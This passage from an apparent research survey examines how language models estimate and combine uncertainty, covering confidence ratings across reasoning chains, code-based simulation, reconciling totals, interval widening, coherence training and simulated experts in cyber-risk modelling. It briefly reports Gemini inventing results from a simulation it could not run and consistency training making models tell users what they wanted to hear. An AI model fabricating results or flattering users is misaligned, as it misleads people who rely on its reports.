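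The ratings were also nearly useless for telling which chains had gone wrong. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among steps at the same position, the whole-chain ratings scored between 0.500 and 0.561. A rule that only counts steps, and treats longer chains as more likely to have gone wrong, scored between 0.69 and 0.74. This rule has a built-in advantage because a chain with an error in it stays wrong, but whole-chain confidence ought to fall for the same reason.

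These ratings were too uniform to show how the models combined them, since averaging equal ratings and taking the lowest give the same answer. A better test would include one doubtful step, such as a measurement that is right only 70% of the time. Averaging that step with nine others rated at 95% would give 92.5%, but the probability that all ten steps are right cannot exceed 70%.

### Inserting doubt into a solution

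In a second experiment, Theron cut solutions off right after the first wrong step, replaced both ratings with either 95% or 10%, and had the model continue. Theron did the same after correct steps in flawless solutions. The table shows how often the model then reached the right answer.

| Model | After a wrong step, rated 95% | After a wrong step, rated 10% | After a correct step, rated 95% | After a correct step, rated 10% |
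|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

A low rating helped all four models recover from mistakes, even though it didn't identify the error. It also led them to abandon correct work. Telling the models to re-examine earlier steps whenever the whole-chain rating was below 50% strengthened both effects for Llama. It then recovered from 32.5% of wrong steps but finished only 53.4% of the solutions that had been correct so far.

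So the models can use confidence ratings, but the ones they produce themselves aren't useful. A separate checking program could provide the ratings instead, if it were accurate enough. For Llama without the extra instruction, a low rating raised accuracy by 10.2 percentage points after a wrong step and lowered it by 13.0 after a correct one. The program would therefore help overall only if more than 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0) = 56% of the steps it flagged were wrong. This break-even point was 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral.

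False alarms also accumulate along the chain. Theron points out that a checker that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps has only a 77% chance of getting through five correct steps without a false alarm.

### Does the finding extend to frontier models?

Confidence hasn't been shown to fall as steps accumulate. Theron warns that the results may not apply to models with 70 billion parameters or more, or to models trained to reason at length. Studies of larger models offer related evidence but address different questions.

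*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five larger open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, as research agents that searched the web to answer difficult questions. The agents stated their confidence at every step. In runs of at least 11 steps, their average confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end, which was still far too high, since only 31% of those runs succeeded.

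Halfway through a run, stated confidence predicted failure little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.60, but at the last step it reached 0.85. Li, Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to agents changing direction. On one set of questions, agents changed approach in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. Because an agent can abandon a failed search and still find the answer, not every step has to be right, and the limits for a chain don't apply directly. Recovering this way is harder in coding, because commands change files that later steps depend on. In a coding test of three of the models, confidence at the halfway point was more informative, with AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.78.

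Reasoning can also make large commercial models more overconfident. *Beyond Calibration: Temporal LLM Confidence Assessment Across Languages and Local Settings* (2026) compared the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after they solved problems. Calibration often improved afterwards, but on logic problems Sonnet's average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 34 to 47 percentage points.

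One possible reason is that a model commits to an answer early. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues that each new piece of text then tends to agree with that answer, which raises confidence without making the answer more likely to be right. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), the probability that a small vision-language model assigned to its final answer rose at a similar rate during reasoning whether the answer was right or wrong.

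Early commitment to an answer would also complicate any test that counts written steps. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer in three mid-sized open reasoning models. The probability tended to jump at a single step, typically by 4.6 times as much as the next-largest rise, and much of the reasoning came after the model had settled on its answer. If those later steps don't affect the answer, counting a risk of error for each one would make the answer look less reliable than it is.

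Testing whether Theron's result holds for frontier reasoning models would require asking them for both ratings on problems hard enough that they often fail.

### Calculating the uncertainty from outside

Another approach calculates the uncertainty of a chain from how much the model's choices vary, rather than from its stated confidence. *SAUP* (2024) combines the uncertainty of each step, giving more weight to steps that matter more in the situation. One version learns the weights from hand-labelled examples, which are expensive to produce, and it may not work well in new settings.

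Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, avoid the labels by dividing the uncertainty of each step into two parts:

uncertainty of step t = H(yₜ | earlier choices) + I(yₜ ; earlier choices)

Here yₜ is the choice made at step t. H measures how much that choice still varies once the earlier ones are fixed, and I measures how much it depends on them. Suppose an agent ordering a worktop is equally likely to pick either of two suppliers, and each sells a single, different thickness. Once the agent has picked a supplier, the thickness is certain, so H is zero for that step. But the thickness varies from run to run because the supplier does, so I is one bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss.

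Measuring the inherited part exactly would mean following every possible sequence of choices, so UProp samples ten runs instead. At each step it draws ten possible choices and follows one. If the other choices at an earlier step closely resemble the one it followed, that step passes on little uncertainty. UProp adds up both parts over all steps, adjusts for the length of the run, and averages over the runs.

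The result is a score for ranking answers, not the probability that a chain is right. It counts inherited uncertainty more than once. In the worktop example, the order has only two possible outcomes and so one bit of uncertainty, but adding up the steps gives two bits. The length adjustment is meant to stop long chains from scoring as uncertain just because they are long, but it also removes some of the fall in confidence that a longer chain should produce.

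UProp still predicted failure slightly better than simpler methods. On tasks in a Linux system, its average AUROC over five models was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best alternative, which averaged the uncertainty of the separate steps. On questions that required several facts, the averages were 0.628 and 0.593. Without the inherited part, the Linux scores fell by 4 to 7 percentage points. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 Nano, are now well out of date.

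Token probabilities from a single run can also help predict wrong answers. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on how these probabilities changed during a solution. For Llama-3.1-8B on school word problems, it predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.783. In Theron's experiment, the lowest whole-chain rating that the same model stated during a solution had an AUROC of only 0.550. The comparison favours the classifier, because it learned from labelled answers and Theron had removed the problems that the model nearly always solved or nearly always failed. Even so, the difference fits Kumaran's finding that token probabilities can be more informative than stated ratings.

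But outside measures aren't always better. In the tests of research agents, the confidence stated at the last step predicted failure better than any of the token-based measures for every combination of model and question set. Li, Yu and colleagues did not test UProp.

### When several agents share the work

Many systems divide a long task among several agents, none of which sees the whole chain. Xia and colleagues describe how this can cause cascading failure, in which a later component treats a weakly supported result as settled and builds on it.

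The agents' probabilities may also be inconsistent with one another. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which four agents forecast which part of the AI industry would produce the largest US start-up IPO of 2026. Each agent estimated the probability for only one category: infrastructure, model developers, applications or everything else. Exactly one category must win, so the four probabilities should sum to 100%, but they summed to 250%.

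A system of several agents can give incoherent probabilities even if each agent is coherent. Suppose one agent gives a 50% chance that the wiring overruns and a 45% chance that both the wiring and the plumbing do, while another gives 40% and 35%. A system that takes the wiring figure from the second agent and the joint figure from the first will give a 45% chance that both overrun but only a 40% chance that the wiring does. Kotawala proves that coherent agents guarantee a coherent system only if no rule links questions that belong to different agents.

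Kotawala adjusted each of four models' answers to sets of related forecasting questions so that they were coherent, then assigned each question to one of the models at random. The combined answers were incoherent in 94% of the sets where exactly one outcome had to occur, and in 33% of the sets about two events happening together. Averaging all four models' answers to every question would have kept them coherent, but at four times the cost. Replacing the four models with four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 roughly halved the average error in the first kind of set, so differences between models explain only part of the problem.

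The agents' probabilities are incoherent partly because each agent doesn't see the other questions. On 20 sets, Kotawala showed each agent the other outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must sum to 100%, and the other agents' answers. The average distance from coherence fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but no set became fully coherent.

Stronger models made smaller errors. The average distance for sets with exactly one winner fell from 0.118 to 0.072 with a group that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. For four outcomes, a distance of 0.072 means the total is typically about 14 percentage points away from 100%. The combined answers were still incoherent in 98% of cases, though Kotawala had switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning. In a separate test, a frontier reasoning model could consult the agents repeatedly before submitting all the answers itself. It was coherent in all 200 trials but needed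 nearly seven calls per question.

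## Correcting incoherent estimates

The right correction depends on the error. A simulation will correctly combine the cost estimates for a kitchen renovation, but it won't reveal that the wiring estimate is far too low. If every range is widened, fewer actual costs will fall outside them, but the range for the total may still be inconsistent with the ranges for its parts.

### Combining inputs with a program

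If a model has sensible inputs but combines them badly, it can write a program to combine them instead. Filbry and colleagues saw the difference in their problems about fictional proteins. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given two measurements and had to estimate how likely each of four proteins was to have produced them.

| Protein | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | With code | Researchers' own simulation |
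|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10% | 55% | 37% | 36% |
| Glycorectin | 1% | 45% | 21% | 22% |
| Luminase | 4% | 0% | 15% | 16% |
| Somatoplexin | 85% | 0% | 27% | 26% |

The figures in the first column came from a simulation that Gemini described but could not run. When told not to simulate, Gemini stopped making up results but simplified too much, often treating the average of an uncertain quantity as its exact value. This led it to assign zero probability to two proteins whose combined probability was 42%. Zeros are particularly harmful because no later evidence can raise them. When Gemini could run Python, it wrote a program that drew a million random values for each protein, and every answer came within 1.5 percentage points of the researchers' figures.

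Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models*, tested an early version of this idea on a set of problems called BLInD. Each problem describes two to ten linked events and gives every probability needed to solve it. For example, event G has a 40% chance, and event P has a 22% chance if G happens and an 87% chance if it doesn't. The chance of P is therefore 0.4 × 0.22 + 0.6 × 0.87 = 61%. Answers within one percentage point of the correct value counted as correct.

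| How GPT-4 answered | Correct, all problems | Correct, ten events |
|---|---|---|
| A number only, without examples | 14% | 2% |
| Written reasoning | 24% to 29% | 6% to 7% |
| Arithmetic in Python | 48% to 49% | 7% to 10% |
| Monte Carlo simulation in Python | 94% to 95% | 85% to 88% |
| ProbLog, a language for probabilistic logic | 98% | 96% |

Doing the arithmetic in Python wasn't enough, because GPT-4 still had to derive the right formula, which gets long when there are ten events. To write a simulation, it only had to describe how the events come about, in the right order, and let the program count the results. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones can solve simple problems of this kind without code, but for complicated ones, simulating should still work better than deriving a formula.

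The short simulation below gives each of the five items in the kitchen budget a 90% interval of $8,000 to $12,000 and lets a common factor, such as the contractor's hourly rate, affect all of them.

```
rho = 0.5               # correlation between any two costs
sd  = 2000 / 1.645      # standard deviation for 10,000 ± 2,000

repeat 100,000 times:
    shared = random_normal()      # affects every item on this job
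    total  = 0
    for each of the 5 items:
        own   = random_normal()   # affects this item only
        total = total + 10000
                + sd * (sqrt(rho) * shared + sqrt(1 - rho) * own)
    save total

print the 5% and 95% quantiles of the saved totals
```

Each call to `random_normal()` draws a value from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The two square roots keep each item's uncertainty the same, so changing `rho` changes only how the items move together. The program prints roughly $42,300 to $57,700, in line with the formula for sums. Nobody has measured `rho`, but trying other values takes seconds and shows how much the answer depends on it.

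A saved simulation also prevents contradictions between linked questions, because every probability is a share of the same simulated kitchens. This works only if every question goes to the same program. A model that writes a new simulation in each conversation may choose different inputs. Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of a model's probabilities that carries over between conversations and that people can inspect.

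### Good arithmetic on bad inputs

*Introducing Squiggle AI* (Gooen, 2025) describes a tool built around this approach. A user types a question, such as whether to open a bubble tea shop in Berkeley, and a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet at launch) writes a program in Squiggle, a language for estimates with uncertain inputs. The model then repairs the code until it runs. Optional steps check for suspicious results, revise the estimates and improve the documentation. A typical program has 100 to 200 lines and takes at most three minutes to produce.

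Gooen warns users not to trust the model's distributions, which are "often highly overconfident" even though the prompts include warnings against this. The programs also often omit important considerations. One program estimated that smoking brings a teenager $500 to $2,000 a year in social benefits, a range that Gooen calls clearly overconfident. Different runs on the same question often gave very different results, so Gooen suggests generating two to four programs and then heavily changing the inputs. The team had no quantitative measure of how good the estimates were.

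Having a program do the arithmetic can even make answers worse. In an experiment in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, by Fortuna and Bertalanič, small models listed the factors in a rough estimate and a program multiplied them. The share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. The models had chosen poor factors, and a product of several bad guesses can be further from the truth than one direct guess. Larger models may choose better factors, but the program can't check their choices.

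### Making a total agree with its parts

Suppose a model puts the wiring at $10,000, the plumbing at $8,000 and, in another conversation, the two together at $24,000. At least one of these must change. There are several ways to do it:

| Method | Wiring | Plumbing | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | $10,000 | $8,000 | $24,000 |
| Projection | $12,000 | $10,000 | $22,000 |
| Weighted projection | $11,000 | $9,000 | $20,000 |
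| Averaging the total with the sum | $11,667 | $9,333 | $21,000 |
| Using the sum | $10,000 | $8,000 | $18,000 |

Projection adjusts the answers so that the parts add up to the total, keeping the sum of squared changes as small as possible. The gap here is $6,000, so each of the three numbers moves by $2,000. This treats all three as equally reliable. If the errors are independent and the total's error has four times the variance of each part's, the total should move four times as far as each part, as in the weighted version in the table.

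Projection always brings incoherent answers, taken as a whole, closer to the truth. The real bills must add up, so the true numbers are one of the coherent sets. The straight line from the model's answers to the nearest coherent set meets the coherent sets at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, moving along that line brings the answers closer to every coherent set, including the true one. Dragonevskiy uses the same geometry for forecasts and shows that projecting incoherent probabilities improves their Brier score whatever the outcome.

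The guarantee applies to the combined error, so individual estimates can still get worse. If each bill comes to $9,000, the model's original answers are wrong by $1,000, $1,000 and $6,000. After projection, they are wrong by $3,000, $1,000 and $4,000. The sum of squared errors falls by about a third, but the error in the wiring estimate grows from $1,000 to $3,000.

Lower squared error doesn't always mean more correct answers. Dragonevskiy projected the probabilities of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, without further training. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs made up of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that worded the same question in two ways. This can happen when a true claim gets 60% under one wording and 30% under another. Projection changes both to 45%, which is below 50%, so the model gets both wrong instead of one.

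The population estimates for Chicago show why it helps to know which answer is weaker. Shah and colleagues had found that adding up a model's estimates for small areas gave a better figure for a tract than asking about the tract directly. Unweighted projection did worse than this simple sum for tracts and for the small areas within them, for all three models and both quantities tested. It spread the error in the direct answers to the better estimates. Averaging had a similar drawback. Scaling GPT-6.1 Sol's small-area estimates to match the averaged total raised their typical error from about 20% to 23%.

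Someone with records of past kitchens could compare the model's direct totals and its sums with the real bills, and give more weight to whichever had been closer. Without such records, it makes sense to look into the reason for a large gap before splitting it. The combined figure might include repairing the walls, which neither part does, and then the answer is to add a third item. (Asking for everything in one conversation also produces numbers that add up, but it made most of the models' small-area estimates less accurate.)

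These methods reconcile single figures. The ends of ranges shouldn't normally add up, so the ranges need a simulation based on the reconciled figures.

### Widening intervals that are too narrow

A model's past answers can also show how much to widen its ranges. Epstein and colleagues did this with a method called split conformal adjustment. For example, a builder who has the final wiring bills for 19 past jobs could ask the model for a 90% range for each bill, based only on the original plans.

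1. Score each range by how far the bill fell outside it. For a range from L to U and a bill y, the score is the larger of L − y and y − U. A bill inside the range gets a negative score.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply the desired coverage by one more than the number of jobs, and round up. Here, 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the builder takes the 18th score, which is the second highest.
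4. Move both ends of every new range outwards by that score. If it is $2,500, a range of $8,000 to $12,000 becomes $5,500 to $14,500.

If the score in step 3 is negative, the model's ranges were too wide and the same step narrows them.

The method works because, if the new job is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking of all 20 jobs. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being in the lowest 18 places, and the widened range contains the bill whenever it is. This reasoning needs no assumption about bell curves or about how the model produced its ranges, but it does need enough past jobs, at least 99 for a 99% range.

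The assumption that the new job is like the old ones is called exchangeability, and it can easily fail. 90% coverage is not guaranteed if the 19 jobs were modern flats and the new one is a century-old house, or if copper prices have jumped since. Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all jobs, so coverage may be higher for simple jobs and lower for difficult ones. Adding $2,500 at each end makes little sense if some jobs cost $1,000 and others $50,000. Working with logarithms would widen each range by a percentage instead.

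Epstein and colleagues divided FermiEval into two sets of 500 questions and applied the method to three small models, whose 99% intervals had contained only about 65% of the answers. After the adjustment, coverage was close to the requested level throughout. The Winkler score, which penalises both width and misses, improved by an average of 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99% (the abstract gives an overall figure of 54%), so the better coverage outweighed the extra width. The conditions were close to ideal, though, because both sets of questions came from the same kind of contest, and a household asking about one kitchen has no comparable set from which to calculate the adjustment.

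Widening the model's ranges doesn't correct a badly centred estimate. If its estimates for wiring are usually half the real cost, the widened ranges will contain the real cost often enough, but they'll be very wide. Correcting the estimates first would give narrower ranges.

A builder who widens the five item ranges still has to decide how the costs are correlated. A builder who has the final totals of past jobs can avoid this by applying the four steps to the model's ranges for totals instead, because any correlation between the costs has already affected the misses.

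### What averaging removes

When a model gives a different answer each time, the obvious remedy is to ask several times and take the average. Fortuna and Bertalanič divide the error in such answers into three parts. The model may estimate too high or too low in general, it may make an error on a particular question that recurs every time, and its answers to the same question may scatter. If N answers scatter independently, the average of them has an expected squared error of

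(general bias)² + variance of the recurring errors + variance of the scatter / N

Averaging a model's repeated estimates reduces only the error caused by random variation among them. If its estimates for wiring a certain house centre on $10,000 with a standard deviation of $1,000, the average of 30 estimates will have a standard deviation of less than $200. But if the actual bill is $14,000, that average will still be about $4,000 too low.

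Recurring errors, which a model repeats when it answers the same question again, were by far the largest source of error in a study of 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 rough-estimate questions. In the median model, they accounted for 91% of the variance. Thirty answers were equivalent to only about 1.1 independent ones, and averaging them reduced the typical error by 1.7%. If the models' errors had been only scatter, with no general bias or recurring errors, averaging would have reduced the typical error by 74% to 79%.

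Having copies of a model discuss their answers didn't help much either. Three rounds of debate in teams of five reduced disagreement by 93% but left the recurring errors practically unchanged. Agreement after a debate is therefore poor evidence that an answer is right. Combining five different models of similar accuracy helped more, reducing the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of a single model. But different models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, and none of the 4,928 combinations was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

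These models were small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and had extended reasoning switched off, so stronger models may behave differently. The little evidence from larger models agrees with these results. Asking GPT-6.1 Sol twelve times for the population of a tract and averaging the answers hardly improved its estimates. Averaging does help when the answers vary widely. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, it reduced one small model's error by 22%. Asking a question in three or four different wordings is an easy way to check how much the answers vary. If they barely differ, averaging more of them won't help.

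New information can do more to correct an estimate than repeated runs. *PPDL* (Mandel, Baudart and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming language for tasks that take several calls to a model. It runs the whole task many times, scores each run with checks that the developer chooses, and returns a distribution of answers weighted by those scores. In one example, a model wrote a formula for a sequence of numbers in each of five runs. Three runs produced the same wrong formula, and one produced the right one. A majority vote would have chosen the wrong formula, but the checks gave the right one a weight of more than 99.9%. That weight shouldn't be read as a calibrated probability, because it depends on the quality of the checks, one of which was a language model's opinion.

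### Training a model to be coherent

All of the methods so far leave the model as it was. Another possibility is to train the incoherence out. In *Position* (2026), Pres, Li and colleagues point out that standard training scores each answer separately, so it never directly penalises two answers for contradicting each other. They propose adding a score for groups of related answers:

training objective = score for each answer + λ × consistency of related answers

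The number λ sets the weight given to consistency. The framework also allows two stricter versions, one that permits only perfectly consistent models and one that moves the model towards the nearest consistent set of answers.

Andrews suggests three possible bases for the consistency score for probabilities and decisions. The first is the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book, which rests on de Finetti's theorem. The other two are theorems that extend the idea from beliefs to choices. Afriat's theorem gives the conditions under which one consistent set of preferences could explain all of someone's purchases at different prices. A result by Echenique and Saito does the same for investments under uncertainty, where both beliefs and preferences matter. All three tests work without known outcomes, but Andrews reports no training experiments.

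A model could earn such a reward without becoming useful. The forecaster who expects every kitchen item to cost one dollar would get a perfect consistency score. A model that always answered 50% would also get a perfect score on statements and their negations. To prevent such trivial solutions, Pres and colleagues keep the score for individual answers in their objective.

Dragonevskiy's experiments show that training a model to give coherent probabilities can make its answers worse. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could make from its answers to statements, their negations and the same statements in another format. The training also rewarded correct answers to separate factual questions. Before training, the sum of the model's probabilities for a statement and its negation typically differed from 100% by 47 percentage points. Afterwards, the difference was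 less than one point. But in two of the four training runs, the model could no longer answer simple questions that required linking facts. Some of the failed models gave almost everything 50%, and others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but bore little relation to the truth.

Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on the statements used in the bets, wherever the truth was known. Eight of ten runs now met his standard for stability, and the models were as accurate on facts as models trained without the betting penalty (85% against 83%). The accuracy penalty alone reduced contradictions between statements and their negations by more than half, but the betting penalty was needed to make answers agree across formats.

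The same recipe was less reliable on a 7-billion-parameter model. Contradictions between statements and their negations almost disappeared, but in one of four runs accuracy on facts fell to 51%. A low incoherence score can also mislead. The untrained version of this model was close to coherent on most questions partly because it was almost certain of nearly every answer, and a model that gives only 0% or 100% can easily be consistent.

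A developer who wanted coherent cost estimates would therefore also need to score the model against real bills. The accuracy penalty can't be applied to questions without known answers, such as the risk of a disaster that has never happened, so a model could learn to give consistent but uninformative answers to them. Consistency training can also reinforce an existing fault, because it doesn't determine which of two conflicting answers should change. Pres and colleagues cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made test models more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

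### Is language the wrong basis for the task?

Some critics think none of these corrections addresses the real problem. In *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue that models trained on text learn from descriptions of the world, which leave out most of the numbers. If an insurer's records are summarized as "losses were worse than expected", no model, however large, can recover the losses from that sentence. They add that a language model's answers vary between runs, that nobody can trace its figures back to the underlying records, and that its stated confidence is just more text. They propose training models directly on numerical records and using language models only to take questions and explain results. All three are affiliated with a company, Duo Dimensio, and their paper presents such a system.

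The first point is a theorem about information, but it applies only when the description leaves out something the answer needs. The BLInD problems stated every probability in words, and GPT-4 extracted them all correctly but failed at the calculation, which code then fixed. When a model writes a program to read an insurer's files, the program takes the losses directly from the files, so they never have to be described in words.

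Code also addresses much of the complaint that results vary and can't be traced. Gemini's protein simulation used a fixed random seed, so rerunning it gives the same result, and anyone can read which inputs it used. Vandeventer and colleagues reply that tools improve a model's access to records but don't change its basis in language. That is true of the decisions the model still makes, such as which distribution to use and which costs depend on one another. Where good records exist, a program or a specialised model can estimate these from the data. But there are no records of the wiring behind a particular wall, so a model trained on numbers would also have to guess.

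The critics want ranges with guaranteed coverage, whatever the shape of the distribution. Conformal adjustment already gives a language model's ranges this guarantee, under the same assumption that new cases resemble old ones.

### Choosing a correction

| Fault | Method | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model combines inputs wrongly | Simulation by code | Arithmetic, skewed costs, and contradictions between answers from the same program | Narrow or badly centred inputs, missing items, wrong correlations |
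| A total and its parts disagree | Projection or reconciliation | The disagreement and, with projection, some of the overall squared error | Errors that all the answers share; single figures may get worse |
| Intervals are too narrow | Conformal adjustment | Average coverage on similar questions | Badly centred estimates, uneven coverage, unfamiliar kinds of question |
| Answers change between runs or wordings | Averaging | Scatter | Errors that recur every time |
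| Separate conversations contradict each other | Coherence training with an accuracy penalty | Contradictions of the kinds used in training | Missing knowledge, and questions with no known answers to learn from |

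## Using model estimates in high-stakes decisions

People often use an estimate only to judge whether something will stay within a limit, such as a budget. A small error in the estimate can then change the decision.

Suppose the household can spend $55,000 on the five kitchen items, whose costs each have a 90% interval of $8,000 to $12,000. By the formula for the variance of a sum, the chance that the total exceeds this budget is about 3% if the costs are independent and 14% if their correlation is 0.5.

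| Correlation between costs | Total above 550 | Total above 600 | Total above 550 if each item's range should be twice as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.01% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 0.3% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.7% | 30% |
| 1 | 21% | 5% | 34% |

Suppose the household can arrange a loan in advance for a $500 fee, and running out of money halfway through the job would cost an extra $5,000. The loan is worth the fee if the chance of running out is above 10%. So the household should skip the loan if the costs are independent and take it if their correlation is 0.5, even though the expected total is $50,000 in both cases.

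If the limit is 500, the expected total, the chance of exceeding it is 50% whatever the correlation between costs. If the limit is 600, that chance is more than 100 times higher when the costs have a correlation of 0.5 than when they are independent. Errors in propagating uncertainty therefore matter most for unlikely outcomes, and many high-stakes decisions are about unlikely outcomes.

### When nobody knows how the inputs are related

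The table assumes that the costs never tend to offset one another. Without any assumption about how they are related, the chance of exceeding 550 could be anywhere from 0% to about 48%, given the five ranges. It is zero if a high bill for one item always comes with savings on the others that bring the total back to 500. The upper limit is about 48% because the most expensive 48% of outcomes for each item average about 110, or about 550 for all five. Those outcomes could occur together in combinations that always put the total just above 550.

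Probability bounds analysis calculates such ranges. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) extends it to cases where both the inputs' distributions and the dependence between them are only partly known. Each poorly known input gets a probability box, a pair of curves that bound its true cumulative distribution.

Iskandar's example is a country deciding whether to admit a herd of animals after testing ten of them. The chance that an animal is infected lies between 0.02% and 0.32%, with a median of 0.16%. An outbreak would cost between 5 and 20 million, with a mean of 10 million. The test's error rates are also uncertain, but their distributions are known. The calculation has three steps:

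1. Divide each of the four inputs into 20 slices with a probability of 5% each, and find the lowest and highest value that each slice could contain.
2. Combine the slices in every possible way, which gives 160,000 cells, and calculate the lowest and highest loss in each cell.
3. Spread the probability over the cells so that a large loss is as likely as possible, then so that it is as unlikely as possible, without changing the 5% in any slice or breaking any dependence that is known.

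The chance of a loss above 3 million came out between 0% and 47.7% when all the inputs were independent. When the dependence between the herd's risks and the test's accuracy was unknown, the upper limit rose to 52.5%. So most of the width came from vague inputs, and unknown dependence added about five percentage points. In the kitchen example, the inputs have exact distributions and all of the width comes from unknown dependence. (Some of Iskandar's upper limits fall by a few tenths of a point when an assumption is dropped. Exact limits could never do that, so differences this small are probably numerical error.)

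A range of 0% to 48% doesn't settle whether the household should take the loan, because it includes the break-even point of 10%. Iskandar describes several rules for such cases. One is to choose an option if its worst case is better than the other's best case, but neither option here meets that condition. A more cautious rule is to choose the option with the best worst case, which here is the loan.

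It may be better to find out more about how the costs depend on each other. If the household can rule out costs that offset one another, the range shrinks to the table's 3% to 21%. If one contractor applies the same uncertain hourly rate to everything, the answer is near the top of that range.

Iskandar points out that the bounds are only as reliable as the evidence behind them. If a model's ranges for the items are too narrow, a bound calculated from them can be too low.

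### Language models in place of experts

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has used a language model's estimates in a much larger calculation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated how much AI adds to the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, they multiplied four factors:

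annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The study required thousands of estimates because each factor depends on how capable the attackers' AI is. One ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from every expert in each round. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, therefore played five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Each simulated expert read descriptions of hacking tasks that the attackers' AI could supposedly complete, then estimated each factor and gave a range.

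An attack succeeds only if every step does. Murray and colleagues asked for the chance of each step given success at the previous one, so they could multiply the answers without assuming that the steps were independent. Multiplying them is correct as long as an attacker reaches a step only after completing all the earlier ones.

A Monte Carlo simulation combined the experts' ranges. Each draw picked one expert at random and took every factor from that expert. This preserves an important kind of correlation, because an expert who expects more attackers than the others do may also expect more damage. But once the simulation has picked an expert and a level of AI capability, it appears to draw the four factors separately. If an expert tends to err in the same direction on several factors, the range for the total will be too narrow.

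Nine human experts also estimated the factors for the ransomware scenario in two rounds, with a group discussion in between. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two limits. This four-part format is meant to reduce overconfidence, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the general approach.

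The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the human estimates, by up to 70%. Multiplying the estimates compounds these differences. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% too low, their product would be 97% too low. In the full calculation, the human estimates could give an increase in risk more than ten times as large as the model's.

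The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. That isn't strong evidence that they were right, since copies of one model tend to share errors. They also sometimes estimated that an AI that could complete a harder task would add less risk than one that could complete only easier tasks. This was inconsistent, because an AI that could complete a harder task was assumed to be able to complete all the easier ones.

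For two of the nine kinds of attack, the calculation even found that current AI reduced the expected damage. Part of the reason was that the model thought AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way. But it had also replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. Murray and colleagues used a distribution whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

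If the most likely damage is 5 million, a range of 1 to 50 million gives a mean of 11.8 million, while a range of 3 to 7 million gives a mean of 5 million. Overprecision can therefore lower the estimate of expected damage as well as make it look more certain.

Nobody knows the true figures, so these comparisons can't show whose estimates were closer. The human experts also made odd mistakes. When asked how much AI would add to a factor, one gave a number that was a third of the figure without AI. A cybersecurity expert checked all the model's estimates for plausibility, but Murray and colleagues still advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

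Using language models to simulate experts has support because human experts are scarce and expensive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes simulated experts as a possible replacement for, or supplement to, human experts, and recommends using them in a structured process like the one used for people. It calls the high correlation between simulated and human estimates promising. But a high correlation doesn't mean the estimates agree. If every model estimate were 70% below the human one, the correlation would still be perfect.

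### A predictor that decides what is safe

A person can reject the result of the cyber models, but some proposed safety systems would act on a probability automatically. The best-developed proposal is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025. LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

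*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns probabilities to statements and has no goals of its own. Its training data would separate facts, such as measurements and proofs, from records that someone said something. Given a record that a surveyor called a wall safe to remove, the predictor would have to estimate whether removing it really is safe. The truth of nearly every claim in its data would likewise be a latent state that it would have to infer.

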